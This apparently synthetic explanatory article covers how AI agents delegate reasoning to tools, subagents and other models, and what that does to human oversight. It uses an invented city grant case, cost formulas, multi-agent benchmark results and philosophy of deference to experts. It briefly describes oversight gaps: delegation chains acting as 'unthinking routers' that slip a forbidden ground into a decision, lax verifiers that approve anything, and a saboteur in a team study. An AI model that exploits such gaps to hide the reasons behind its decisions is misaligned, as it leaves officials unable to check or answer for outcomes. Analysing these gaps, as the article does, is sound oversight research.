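# When an AI agent hands its reasoning to other systems, and what that does to oversight

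## What it means for an agent to delegate its reasoning

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that sends email. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, which produces text piece by piece. Each piece depends only on what the model learned in training and on its context, which is the text it has to work from. The context includes the model's instructions, any documents it has been given, the conversation so far and the results its tools have returned. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a request that names the tool and supplies the input. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the context.

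The tool an agent calls may be another language model. OpenAI's description of what agents do includes working with other agents, alongside planning and using tools. An agent delegates its reasoning when it sends another system or a person a question about what is true or what it should do, so that part of the reasoning happens elsewhere. The recipient is the delegate. An agent that divides up a task and starts other agents to do the parts is an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are subagents. Each subagent has its own context, which contains only the information about the larger task that the orchestrator has given it.

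An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it should follow. Economists have long studied what goes wrong when someone entrusts a task to a party with other motives, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply this problem to AI in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified objective can still lead an agent away from what its principal wanted. Oversight is the ability of people and institutions to understand, correct, stop and answer for what an agent does. One part of it is monitors, the people or programs that read an agent's reasoning or actions to detect problems. Delegation makes oversight harder because the reasons for a decision may arise in a context that nobody responsible for the decision is looking at.

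### The grant case

An invented city gives grants to small businesses, and a bakery applies for 20,000 euros towards a new oven. Its file contains an application form, two years of accounts, a supplier's quotation and a short business plan. Under the city's published criteria, the business must have fewer than fifty employees, spend the money on equipment or premises, be solvent (able to pay its debts as they fall due) and keep or create at least one job through the project. Anyone can check the headcount and the quotation, but assessing solvency and jobs takes judgment, because the accounts may show one weak year and the bakery may not keep a promise to hire.

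The applicant's neighbourhood is the one factor that the rules bar from the decision. The file still includes the address because the city has to confirm that the business exists and write to its owner.

An agent reads the file and recommends approval or refusal. A grants officer then signs the decision, gives a refused applicant the reasons and defends them on appeal. The city is the agent's principal, and the officer is the person who must answer for each decision.

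### Carrying out a decision and reaching one

Suppose the officer has signed a refusal and the agent uses an email program to send the standard letter. The program is carrying out a decision that has already been made. But if, before the officer decides, the agent asks another model whether the bakery is solvent, the model's answer will help determine what the city does.

Researchers drew this line long before language models. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi placed delegated tasks on a scale from pure executive delegation to open delegation. In pure executive delegation, the client (the party that delegates) specifies the task completely and expects only its execution. In open delegation, the client names a result or an abstract action and the contractor works out how to get there. They argued that a client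 who openly delegates a practical action necessarily also delegates some "meta-actions", their term for searching, planning, choosing and solving problems.

That last point matters in practice because delegated reasoning can look like clerical work, as in "Write to the bakery and explain the refusal." If the agent has not fixed the reasons beforehand, the delegate will choose them, and the officer may have to defend them on appeal. As a rough test, the agent has delegated some of its reasoning if two competent delegates, both doing exactly what it asked, could return results different enough to change the decision or the grounds for it.

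Falcone and Castelfranchi accepted openness in delegation because the client often lacks the local and current knowledge needed to specify a task fully, and then has to leave something to the contractor. However, a contractor able to solve problems for itself is more likely to return something the client did not expect. Tomašev and colleagues add that delegation not only divides a task but also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. A programmer can connect the grant agent to a solvency model in an afternoon, but someone must still decide who is accountable for a wrong finding.

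### Five degrees of delegation

How much of its reasoning an agent delegates depends on who frames the question, who weighs the reasons and who could say no, meaning who could reject the delegate's output before it becomes a recommendation. This doesn't include the officer's option to decline to sign afterwards, which is always available. The table applies these three questions to the bakery's file.

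| Degree | What happens | Who frames the question | Who weighs the reasons | Who could say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | A calculator adds up the accounts | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Fact-finding | A search tool supplies facts about the business | The agent | The agent, from what the search returned | The agent |
| Second opinion | Another model reads the file and gives a view | The agent | The other model, then the agent | The agent |
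| Settled sub-question | A subagent decides whether the bakery is solvent | The agent, though the subagent fills in the details | The subagent on solvency, the agent on everything else | The agent, if it examines the finding |
| Full handoff | Another model decides the application and the agent relays the verdict | The other model, apart from the bare request for a verdict | The other model | Nobody before the officer |

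An agent that hands a calculation to another system is hardly delegating its reasoning. Tomašev and colleagues normally use "delegation" only for tasks more complex than a system subroutine, and addition is not that complex. The agent still has to judge which figures to add. If it leaves out an overdue tax bill, the figures will be added correctly but the conclusion about solvency may be wrong, and the agent is responsible for that error.

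When an agent delegates fact-finding, it also hands over a little of the weighing. The agent might ask a search tool whether the bakery is on the company register and whether a court has opened insolvency proceedings. The agent decides what the results mean, but the tool has already selected and ranked them, and a record it doesn't return cannot count for or against the applicant. A search on the bakery's name may also return a news report about crime in its street, which puts the forbidden ground into the agent's context even though nobody asked for it.

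A second opinion goes further because it includes a conclusion. The other model might write that the bakery looks sound but that the promised job is doubtful, and explain why. The agent can agree, disagree or accept only one of the points. This is a second opinion only if the agent deliberates for itself, weighing the reasons in a way that could lead it to reject or change what the other model returned. Whether an agent does this or merely writes as if it did is an empirical question, because the arrangement alone cannot guarantee it.

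When a subagent settles a sub-question, the agent uses the answer, such as "Solvent: yes", as a premise in its recommendation. The agent posed the question, but the subagent had to decide what solvency means for a bakery with seasonal income and a loan from the owner's brother, and that decision may not appear in the answer. The agent can still recommend refusal because of the jobs criterion, but it can object to the solvency finding only by asking for the reasons or checking the accounts again.

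In a full handoff, the agent passes on the whole question and adopts the answer without weighing it. Developers can build this in. OpenAI's *Agents* documentation page describes a setting, "stop_on_first_tool", that makes the output of the first tool call the final response, with no further processing by the language model. By default, the model runs again after the tool returns and writes the final response itself. It can then weigh the tool's output, but it can also simply repeat it. A full handoff can therefore result from the developer's configuration or from the agent's behavior, and only the configuration is visible in the code.

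OpenAI uses "handoff" in a narrower sense. Its *Orchestration and handoffs* tells developers to decide first who owns the final answer. In a handoff, a specialist agent takes over the conversation. When the specialist serves as a tool, a manager agent still owns the reply. In the grant case, an OpenAI handoff would mean the officer hears from the specialist directly and can at least see where the recommendation came from. An agent that relays a verdict under its own name still owns the reply in OpenAI's sense, but it has handed over the reasoning.

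In a delegation chain, a delegate passes part of its task to another delegate. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in the chain may act as an "unthinking router". They borrow the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought, from research on organisations. They suggest that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current models, so a model carries out a request that breaks no hard rule. If the agent asks a model to "assess the bakery's prospects" and that model asks another to "assess trading conditions at this address", each request looks harmless, but the answer the agent receives uses the neighbourhood as a reason.

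### Where the practice comes from

Programs delegated work to one another decades before language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how networked processors can share work when no single node has enough information to solve the whole problem. A node with a task announces it, giving the eligibility requirements, a description of the task, the required contents of a bid and the deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements they have received and submit bids, and the announcing node, called the manager, awards the contract. In Smith's example, a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic, the managers had processing power but no sensors, so they contracted with sensor nodes to collect signals and extract features from them. A contractor can also divide its task and become the manager of the parts, which creates a delegation chain. Each manager remains responsible for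 monitoring the work and processing the results, so the protocol does not provide for a manager that only relays an answer.

In the 2010s, researchers concerned with AI safety also took up delegation as a way to let people supervise reasoning too large for any one of them to follow. *Factored Cognition* (2018), from the research organisation Ought, describes an attempt to split the work of answering hard questions into small, mostly context-free pieces that people could supervise without knowing the big picture. It explains the idea with a thought experiment in which someone has fifteen minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy may call on a hundred more, and so on down, and the problem is to work out which questions would remain out of reach.

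*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the same idea into a training method. A human receives a question and picks subquestions one at a time, and a copy of the model answers each one. After a fixed number of subquestions, the human answers the original question. The model then learns to predict the answers that the human and the copies produce together, which makes its copies more helpful in the next round of training, so the combined answers improve again. A second model learns to imitate the human, to save human effort. The tests covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-coded algorithm in the human's place. The method needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano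 and colleagues acknowledged that the tests did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. They also noted that the trained model discards the decomposition and may solve the problem in a quite different way, so supervising the pieces does not let people see how the finished model reasons.

Language models made it practical to answer the parts of a question separately. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared two methods. In one, a model wrote subquestions and their answers in a single call. In the other, it answered each subquestion in a new context, which left it less opportunity to use irrelevant information from the original question without disclosing it. In the grant case, this is an argument for delegation, because a subagent that receives the accounts without the address cannot rely on the address.

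Tools and subagents then grew out of the same mechanism. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted the term "augmented LLM", which a December 2024 guide by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used for a language model equipped with tools. In a 2025 note on *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Willison recalled seeing Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, pass some research tasks to a "sub-agent" through a tool call. Anthropic's Research system of that year used a lead agent to coordinate specialised subagents working in parallel. Anthropic considered such systems a poor fit for tasks where all agents had to share one context. According to *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), a newsletter from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, this arrangement beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, while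 using 3.75 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Anthropic had written the subagents' roles into the prompt by hand, but Epoch AI expected that developers would soon train models to decide how many subagents to start and how to divide the work.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of agents built a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often produced conflicting contributions and abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by working in separate files, and only Sonnet 5 both shared work and got it merged. Anthropic concluded that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they interact as long-lived peers with their own goals. For now, then, delegation works best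 as a call that returns a result, and the agent may not get the reasons behind that result unless it asks for them.

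## Deciding whether to delegate a piece of reasoning

Whether the grant agent should delegate a question depends mostly on the question. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics that affect the choice, including cost and duration. Six matter most for reasoning, and an agent, or the developer who writes its instructions, can consider them in the order below. The agent then has to decide whether the question is big enough to justify a handoff and whether anyone can check the answer.

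### Six properties of the question

Criticality is the harm a wrong answer would do. A misread date on the supplier's quotation changes nothing, but a wrong finding on solvency means the city either refuses a sound business or pays 20,000 euros to one that is about to close. High stakes justify more effort on accuracy and checking, but they alone don't settle whether to delegate, because a mistake does the same harm whether the agent or a delegate makes it.

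When an agent is uncertain, whether to delegate depends partly on the source of the uncertainty. If the file doesn't show whether a court has opened insolvency proceedings, a delegate with access to the court register can find out. If the file is complete but the accounts are ambiguous, another model reading the same pages has no new information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proved in *PACE* that when all agents hold the same evidence, no exchange of messages between them can add information about the answer. The proof assumes an ideal reasoner. A real model may well do better on a second attempt, but the improvement comes from extra computation, which the agent could also do itself.

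Verifiability is how much work it takes to check an answer. Tomašev and colleagues put mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the easy end and open-ended research at the hard end. If an answer is easy to check, the agent can accept it from a delegate it has no reason to trust. Otherwise, it needs a trusted delegate or extensive supervision. For example, checking the bakery's headcount against the payroll takes the agent seconds, but nobody can confirm that the bakery created the promised job until after the city has paid.

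How easily an answer can be undone depends on when it takes effect. The agent can withdraw a solvency finding from a draft without consequence, but once the officer has signed and the bakery has spent the money, the finding is very hard to undo. The agent can therefore delegate more freely early in the process than late.

Contextuality is how much background a question needs and how sensitive that background is. A delegate can judge the loan from the owner's brother only if it also knows the repayment terms and the owner's plans, and the accounts may reveal what each employee earns. The agent must either pass on all this background, which uses tokens and exposes private data, or leave some of it out and risk a worse answer.

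Subjectivity is how much a good answer depends on preference. For highly subjective tasks, Tomašev and colleagues want a person to say what matters and give feedback during the work. The city's criteria cover a good deal, but not how much weight to give one weak year. If two competent officers could disagree about that without either being wrong, the agent should ask the officer to decide, because no delegate can look up the answer.

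Delegation also has overhead, because the agent has to decide whom to ask, write the request and verify the result. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe a complexity floor, below which an agent should do the task itself. Tasks below the floor have low stakes, little uncertainty and a short duration. Early versions of Anthropic's Research system had no such floor and started as many as fifty subagents for simple queries, according to the company's 2025 post. Anthropic then wrote rules into the prompt. Simple fact-finding got one agent and three to ten tool calls, a direct comparison got two to four subagents, and only complex research could use more than ten.

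### Splitting a question until someone can check each part

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

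This works for much of the solvency question. The agent can ask how much cash the bakery held at year-end, which debts fall due within twelve months and whether any taxes are overdue, and someone can check each answer against the accounts or a register. The rule also makes the agent decide what counts as a correct answer before it sees one. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives.

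The rule works poorly when the answer depends on how the parts combine. Suppose the bakery has little cash but an agreed overdraft, and the bank may cancel the overdraft if sales fall in winter. Three delegates could each verify one of these facts correctly without any of them knowing whether the bakery can pay its debts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme case that amounts to asking whether three coin tosses produced an odd number of heads. Nobody can do better than guess until they know all three tosses.

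Many judgments, unlike the coin example, have no simple rule for combining their parts. To find out whether the owner will hire someone, the agent could ask whether the plan describes the post, whether the budget covers the wage and whether the owner kept earlier promises. A plan can pass all three tests and still be implausible because it assumes sales that no bakery of this size achieves. The agent could add a fourth test for that, and then a fifth, but to decide when the list is long enough, it would have to make the same judgment it was trying to split up.

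A workable version of the rule is to delegate the parts that someone can verify and leave the step that combines them to the agent or the officer. The framework from Tomašev and colleagues allows this, since a delegator can reserve parts of a task for people. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context each agent needs rather than by the type of work. Solvency and the job promise both depend on the accounts and the business plan, so it makes little sense to split them between two delegates who each see half of that material. The headcount needs almost no context, so the agent can safely delegate it separately.

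### Comparing the costs

These considerations often conflict, and a rough calculation can help to weigh them. If the agent settles the solvency question itself, the work costs w. With probability e0 the answer is wrong, which causes a loss L. The expected cost is

w + e0·L

If the agent delegates, it pays d for the handoff, which covers the request and the delegate's work, and k for a check. The delegate is wrong with probability e1. The check catches a share c of the errors, each of which then costs only r to repair, while the errors it misses cost L. The expected cost is

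d + k + e1·[(1 − c)·L + c·r]

Criticality determines L, and uncertainty affects both error rates. Verifiability determines k and c. If a mistake is hard to reverse, r is high even when the check catches it. Passing on context raises d, while leaving it out raises e1. Subjectivity has no term because an error rate is meaningless when there is no wrong answer.

The table uses invented cost units for the solvency question, with L = 1000, w = 20, e0 = 0.10, d = 10, k = 5, c = 0.5 and r = 25. The delegate is a specialist in accounts with an error rate e1 of 0.04, except in the last row, where it lacks important context.

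| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides, without a check | 20 + 0.10 × 1000 | 120 |
| The agent decides, with a check | 20 + 5 + 0.10 × (500 + 12.5) | 76.25 |
| The delegate decides, with a check | 10 + 5 + 0.04 × (500 + 12.5) | 35.5 |
| The delegate decides without important context or a check | 10 + 0.15 × 1000 | 160 |

Delegating with a check costs 35.5, compared with 120 for the agent working alone without one. If the agent used the same check on its own work, its cost would fall to 76.25, so slightly more than half of the saving comes from the check rather than from delegation.

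In the last row, the missing context raises the delegate's error rate to 0.15 and no check is possible, so c and k are both zero. Delegation is the worst choice. Without a check, the break-even error rate is 0.11, since 10 + 0.11 × 1000 = 120. With the check, the break-even rate would be about 0.20 compared with the agent's unchecked work, or about 0.12 if the agent checked its own work too.

Under the formula, a task falls below the complexity floor when the handoff alone costs more than the agent's expected cost of doing the task itself. Delegating such a task cannot be worthwhile, because the delegate's errors can only add to the cost. If counting the bakery's employees costs the agent 2 units, and it has a 1% chance of making an error that would cause a loss of 100, its expected cost is 3. A handoff that costs 10 units would be a waste even if the delegate were never wrong.

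The calculation assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer and that c is known. If the checker often makes the same mistakes as the delegate, c may be much lower than it looks. With c = 0.1, the 35.5 in the table becomes 51.1. The city can estimate the error rates by running the agent and the delegate on old applications with known correct outcomes. With 200 applications, an observed error rate of 4% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from the break-even rate of 11%.

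### One agent against several

Researchers have measured when dividing up work improves results, but many of the comparisons don't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of doing more of it. In 2025, Anthropic's Research system beat a single agent by a wide margin on an internal test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system split the search among subagents and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. But on a public test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variation in performance, and concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. Its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about fifteen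 times as many.

A fair comparison gives the single agent the same budget as the multi-agent system. A simple way to use it is self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies. Of 123 comparisons in which several communicating agents beat a single attempt, 53 no longer showed a gain once the single model could vote over repeated attempts. Against baselines of this kind, or with matched budgets, the multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate. Results from Choi and colleagues (2025) show how debate can seem to help even when voting alone does better. A debate among five agents raised accuracy from 67.0% for a single attempt to 71.5%, but a vote over the five agents' opening answers, before any debate, reached 74.7%.

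In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, giving each system the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. On questions that require combining several facts, with models from three families, the single agent matched or beat the multi-agent designs, except when the researchers degraded its use of its context far enough.

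In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that delegation worked better on tasks with independent parts. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, keeping the prompts and tools the same and matching the maximum number of steps. On financial analysis, where one agent could study company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, a team under an orchestrator scored 63.1% against 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every multi-agent design did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%, because delegation created unnecessary work. In the execution logs for crafting an item, one agent looked up a recipe that was available instantly, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. Across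 all six tasks, the average effect was close to zero (−0.3%), while coordination added between 58% and 515% in overhead.

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of cases. The rule is easy to apply because a developer needs to measure only one number, but the evidence for it is weak. In their own data, single agents averaged 34.4% on a set of command-line tasks, well below the threshold, and adding an orchestrator still made the results 19% worse. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the statistical effect behind the threshold disappears under a stricter correction, and that Kim and colleagues offer the threshold only as a practical guide.

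Yang and Shi then tested the rule on customer service, which is fairly similar to the grant office because the agent has to apply a written policy. They compared a single agent with a team in which an orchestrator talked to a simulated customer, a second agent handled the database and a third advised on policy from a fresh context. Across about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and subject area that passed their technical checks. Its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average in the main analysis. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

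Some of that loss comes from a flaw in the agent team's design. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered the database agent to change a record, the agent did exactly what the order said only a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi fixed this and raised the figure to 72% in a small trial, but didn't rerun the main experiment. Their result is therefore strong evidence against that agent team but weaker evidence against dividing such work at all. The loss still matters because a developer who connects a policy subagent to a grant agent could easily make the same mistake.

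A good division of the work seems to matter more than the number of agents. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that design a team of agents automatically. These mostly lost to self-consistency with five attempts, while costing up to ten times as much. The clear exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, and only with the stronger models. Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that suits delegation, searching long tables of share prices to find which investor reached a profit target first. The automatic designs lost again, but a pipeline designed by experts did very well. One agent extracts the relevant prices and another calculates with them, while ordinary code coordinates the work and picks the winner, which leaves the agents very little to negotiate. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*,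 report that this pipeline raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

Splitting a task doesn't always help, even when the results are easy to verify. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports tests in which models wrote programs and formal proofs that the programs were correct. Splitting the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3 by a significant margin, but Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better when they worked in sequence. A developer who changes the underlying model should therefore test again whether splitting helps.

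### When a file is too long for one agent

Anchan and Sen try to explain why some studies favour a single agent and others a team by identifying two problems. The "attention tax" is the accuracy a model loses as its context fills up, and the "handoff tax" is what goes wrong because a fresh agent works from a summary instead of the full record. Studies that assume a model uses a long context perfectly leave out the attention tax, so in those studies a handoff can only make results worse.

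Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Let h be the handoff tax, a the loss caused by each extra token of context, g the number of tokens that each transaction adds and s the length of the summary. Over N transactions, a single agent carries on average gN/2 − s more tokens than a series of fresh agents that each handle one transaction. Splitting the work pays when this burden costs more than the handoff:

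a·(gN/2 − s) > h, which means N > 2(h + a·s)/(a·g)

For illustration, they assume that each handoff causes a failure about 2% of the time (h = 0.02) and that every thousand tokens of context add about half a percentage point to the failure rate (a = 0.000005 per token). With 400 tokens per transaction (g = 400) and a summary of 300, the threshold is 21.5, so one agent should handle a ledger of up to 21 transactions. For longer ledgers, a fresh agent for each transaction does better than a single agent, but it still risks handoff failures more often than necessary. The best block size for a long ledger is about √(2h/(a·g)), or four to five transactions per agent.

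Anchan and Sen also tested the idea on a real model. They measured both taxes, predicted that splitting the ledger into blocks of five steps would start to help at a length of 10 steps, and then ran ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 steps. The split system did better at every length, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction. They used only one model and one task, and they didn't observe the crossover because they ran nothing shorter than 20 steps.

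The bakery's two years of summary accounts probably take up too little of the agent's attention to justify a handoff. If an applicant submits a year of individual transactions instead, the agent could reasonably give blocks of the ledger to subagents.

A delegate can also help by holding evidence that the agent lacks, but that evidence won't improve the decision unless the agents use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent a different part of the evidence for a four-option multiple-choice question and let them debate. The agents did worse than random guessing. The test used a single open-weight model, so stronger models may do better.

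### Moving reasoning back into the main agent

Anthropic's advice has become more cautious since its Research system. In January 2026 it published a guide to building multi-agent systems whose core argument, according to the website gu-log (2026), was that most people don't need them. In its April guidance on coordination patterns, Anthropic advises teams that have already decided to use several agents to start with the simplest arrangement that could work, and warns that details often get lost when information passes through an orchestrator several times.

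At a workshop in London that spring, an Anthropic engineer redesigned an overcomplicated inventory assistant. According to notes on the website jc-aiwiki, it started with a 400-line prompt and twelve tools. Three of the tools were subagents with completely isolated contexts, including a forecaster and a report writer. The engineer had expected the assistant to pass 83% of its tests, but it passed 62% when he ran them in front of the audience. The score doesn't show how much the subagents contributed to the failures, since the overgrown prompt may have done as much damage. According to Claude briefs' *Agent Decomposition* (2026), the redesign replaced most of the wrappers around subagents with skills, which are instructions the main agent loads when it needs them, and with code that the agent runs itself. It kept one separate agent where isolation was still useful.

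Cost may be the best remaining reason to delegate routine work. In July, Willison (2026) told his programming agent to choose a cheaper model for coding tasks and run it as a subagent. The agent saved the instruction as a note, which he published. In the note, substantial coding goes to a mid-sized model and trivial edits go to a small one, while "judgment, review, and synthesis" stay with the main agent. A grant agent set up this way would have a cheap model copy figures from the accounts, but would itself decide whether they show that the business is solvent.

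## When a full handoff is defensible

An agent that reconsiders a delegate's answer can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If the delegate is much more reliable than the agent, this may happen more often than the agent corrects a wrong answer. A full handoff, in which the agent adopts the answer without weighing it, avoids that loss, although keeping judgment with the main agent, as Willison's note does, looks more cautious. The agent can hand over the whole application this way or a single sub-question such as solvency, and much the same arguments apply to both.

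### How second-guessing lowers accuracy

Suppose a delegate answers yes-or-no questions about solvency and is right 95% of the time. The agent can't tell the delegate's errors from its insights, but it overrides the delegate anyway in 10% of cases, in effect at random. When it follows the delegate, it is right 95% of the time. When it overrides the delegate, it is right only if the delegate was wrong, which happens 5% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

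0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

so second-guessing has cost nine percentage points.

Overriding reduces errors only if the delegate is wrong in more than half of the cases the agent picks, which is hard to achieve when the delegate is good. This delegate makes 50 errors in 1,000 applications. An agent that overrides 100 answers can't lower that number even if it corrects all 50 errors, because it also makes 50 correct answers wrong.

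The philosopher Joseph Raz defended deference to authorities in general with similar reasoning, which Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls the Track Record Argument. Raz imagines someone who first makes up their own mind and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. Their error rate falls to the authority's when the extra weight leads them to agree with it, but otherwise stays at their own higher rate, so they would do best to follow the authority every time. Lackey also describes experiments in which a green light flashed 75% of the time and subjects had to predict the next colour. Rats always chose green and were right 75% of the time. People chose green only 75% of the time, which would make them right in about 62.5% of trials (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

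Language models also lose accuracy when they average an expert's view with their own. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss questions for four rounds, then took a majority vote. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. In the transcripts, the models looked for a compromise between expert and non-expert views. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the teams, because the "expert" was whichever model did best on each question, and nobody knows that in advance. But the teams also fell short of the expert in a survival exercise where the researchers had made one model the expert by giving it the official reasoning. Compromise did help against sabotage, as a team with a saboteur did almost as well as a team without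 one.

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found a similar loss in a single agent. They gave language models a specialist tool, a small neural network that predicts a research paper's field from the papers linked to it by citations. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, a rough measure of a model's size) gave a different answer from the tool about 40% of the time. Its accuracy was 12 to 28 percentage points below the tool's.

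### Proof checkers, planners and routers

A full handoff is easiest to defend when the delegate's method rules out the errors the agent might suspect. A proof checker, for example, is a program that checks whether each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a permitted rule. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms unless the checker has a bug. An agent that rejected such a proof because the theorem seemed implausible would almost always be wrong.

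A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It is sound if every plan it returns would reach the goal, provided the description it received is accurate. Suppose the city wants inspectors to visit all applicants before a deadline. If a sound planner returns a schedule, the agent has no reason to recheck the logic. If the planner finds no schedule, the agent can conclude that none exists only if the planner is also complete, meaning it always finds a plan when there is one.

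Both guarantees cover only the formal version of the question. A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, and if nobody entered the bakery's opening hours, a planner may send an inspector there when it is closed. The agent can hand over the checking, including checks of answers that another model proposed, but someone still has to translate the problem into formal terms correctly.

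Model routers are the everyday case of a full handoff. A router reads a request, chooses one of several models and passes back that model's answer. Tomašev and colleagues describe an older version of the idea, "mixture of experts", in which a routing module decides which specialised subsystems will handle an input. A router is often a small model or a set of rules that could not judge the answer, so little is lost when it doesn't try. Its usefulness depends on choosing the right model, which requires good measurements of how well each model handles each kind of request. If the router misclassifies a request, any bad answer that results goes straight to the user.

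### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about whether people should defer to experts in this way. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief gives a person a "preemptive" reason, one that replaces their own reasons instead of being added to them. The person still remembers their own reasons but stops using them, much as a driver stops at a red light without weighing their hurry against the risk of a fine. In her view, deference is justified if the person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out themselves. Baril's review of the book notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

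Jennifer Lackey thinks experts should instead serve as advisors, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with everything else. Her main reply to the Track Record Argument is that people would be more accurate if they followed an authority except when its answer is highly doubtful, rather than every time. They can recognise a doubtful answer only by comparing it with what else they know. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour and replies that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey takes this to mean that the patient has been weighing the evidence all along. She adds that someone who has set aside their own reasons has no way to choose between two authorities who disagree.

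Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends Zagzebski's position with a different argument. An expert has usually considered the layperson's evidence already, so a layperson who adds it to the expert's verdict either counts it twice or weighs it less well than the expert did. The feeling that an answer is absurd also proves little, since a beginner in logic may think a valid argument is clearly invalid. Grundmann therefore lets laypeople reject an absurd verdict only on grounds from outside the expert's field, for example that the prescribed number of pills is physically impossible to swallow. His argument applies only when the layperson has no reason to think that they hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that several answers are equally rational.

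Much of this disagreement is about whether doubt is a good sign of error. Lackey's policy raises accuracy if the delegate is usually wrong when the agent doubts its answer, and lowers accuracy if the agent's doubts are like those of the logic student. Developers can measure this for an AI agent, and Wang and Vemuri did something close to it. An agent that always followed their tool would have been right about 48% of the time. An agent that always knew when to use the tool and when to use another method would have been right 65.6% of the time, although part of that figure is probably luck, since it counts a case as correct if any method happened to be right. Wang and Vemuri then tried to choose between methods using four signals, including the tool's confidence and the amount of disagreement among neighbouring papers. By their best estimates, such signals could raise accuracy only to between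 50.8% and 53.7%, at most about a third of the possible gain, so the agent had little basis for deciding when to doubt the tool.

### AI systems as authorities

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the dispute to people who use AI systems. Lange rejects "AI Preemptionism", the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Human experts who are out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, but Lange thinks AI systems give no such warning. Many also give a verdict without reasons, so a user who sets aside their own reasons is left with none. These objections apply less clearly to language models, which write out doubts and reasons, though these may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

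Lange wants users to treat the output as one reason among others, but in practice his rule amounts to deference with exceptions. Users should withhold deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

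Otherwise, they should defer. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for this kind of trust, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

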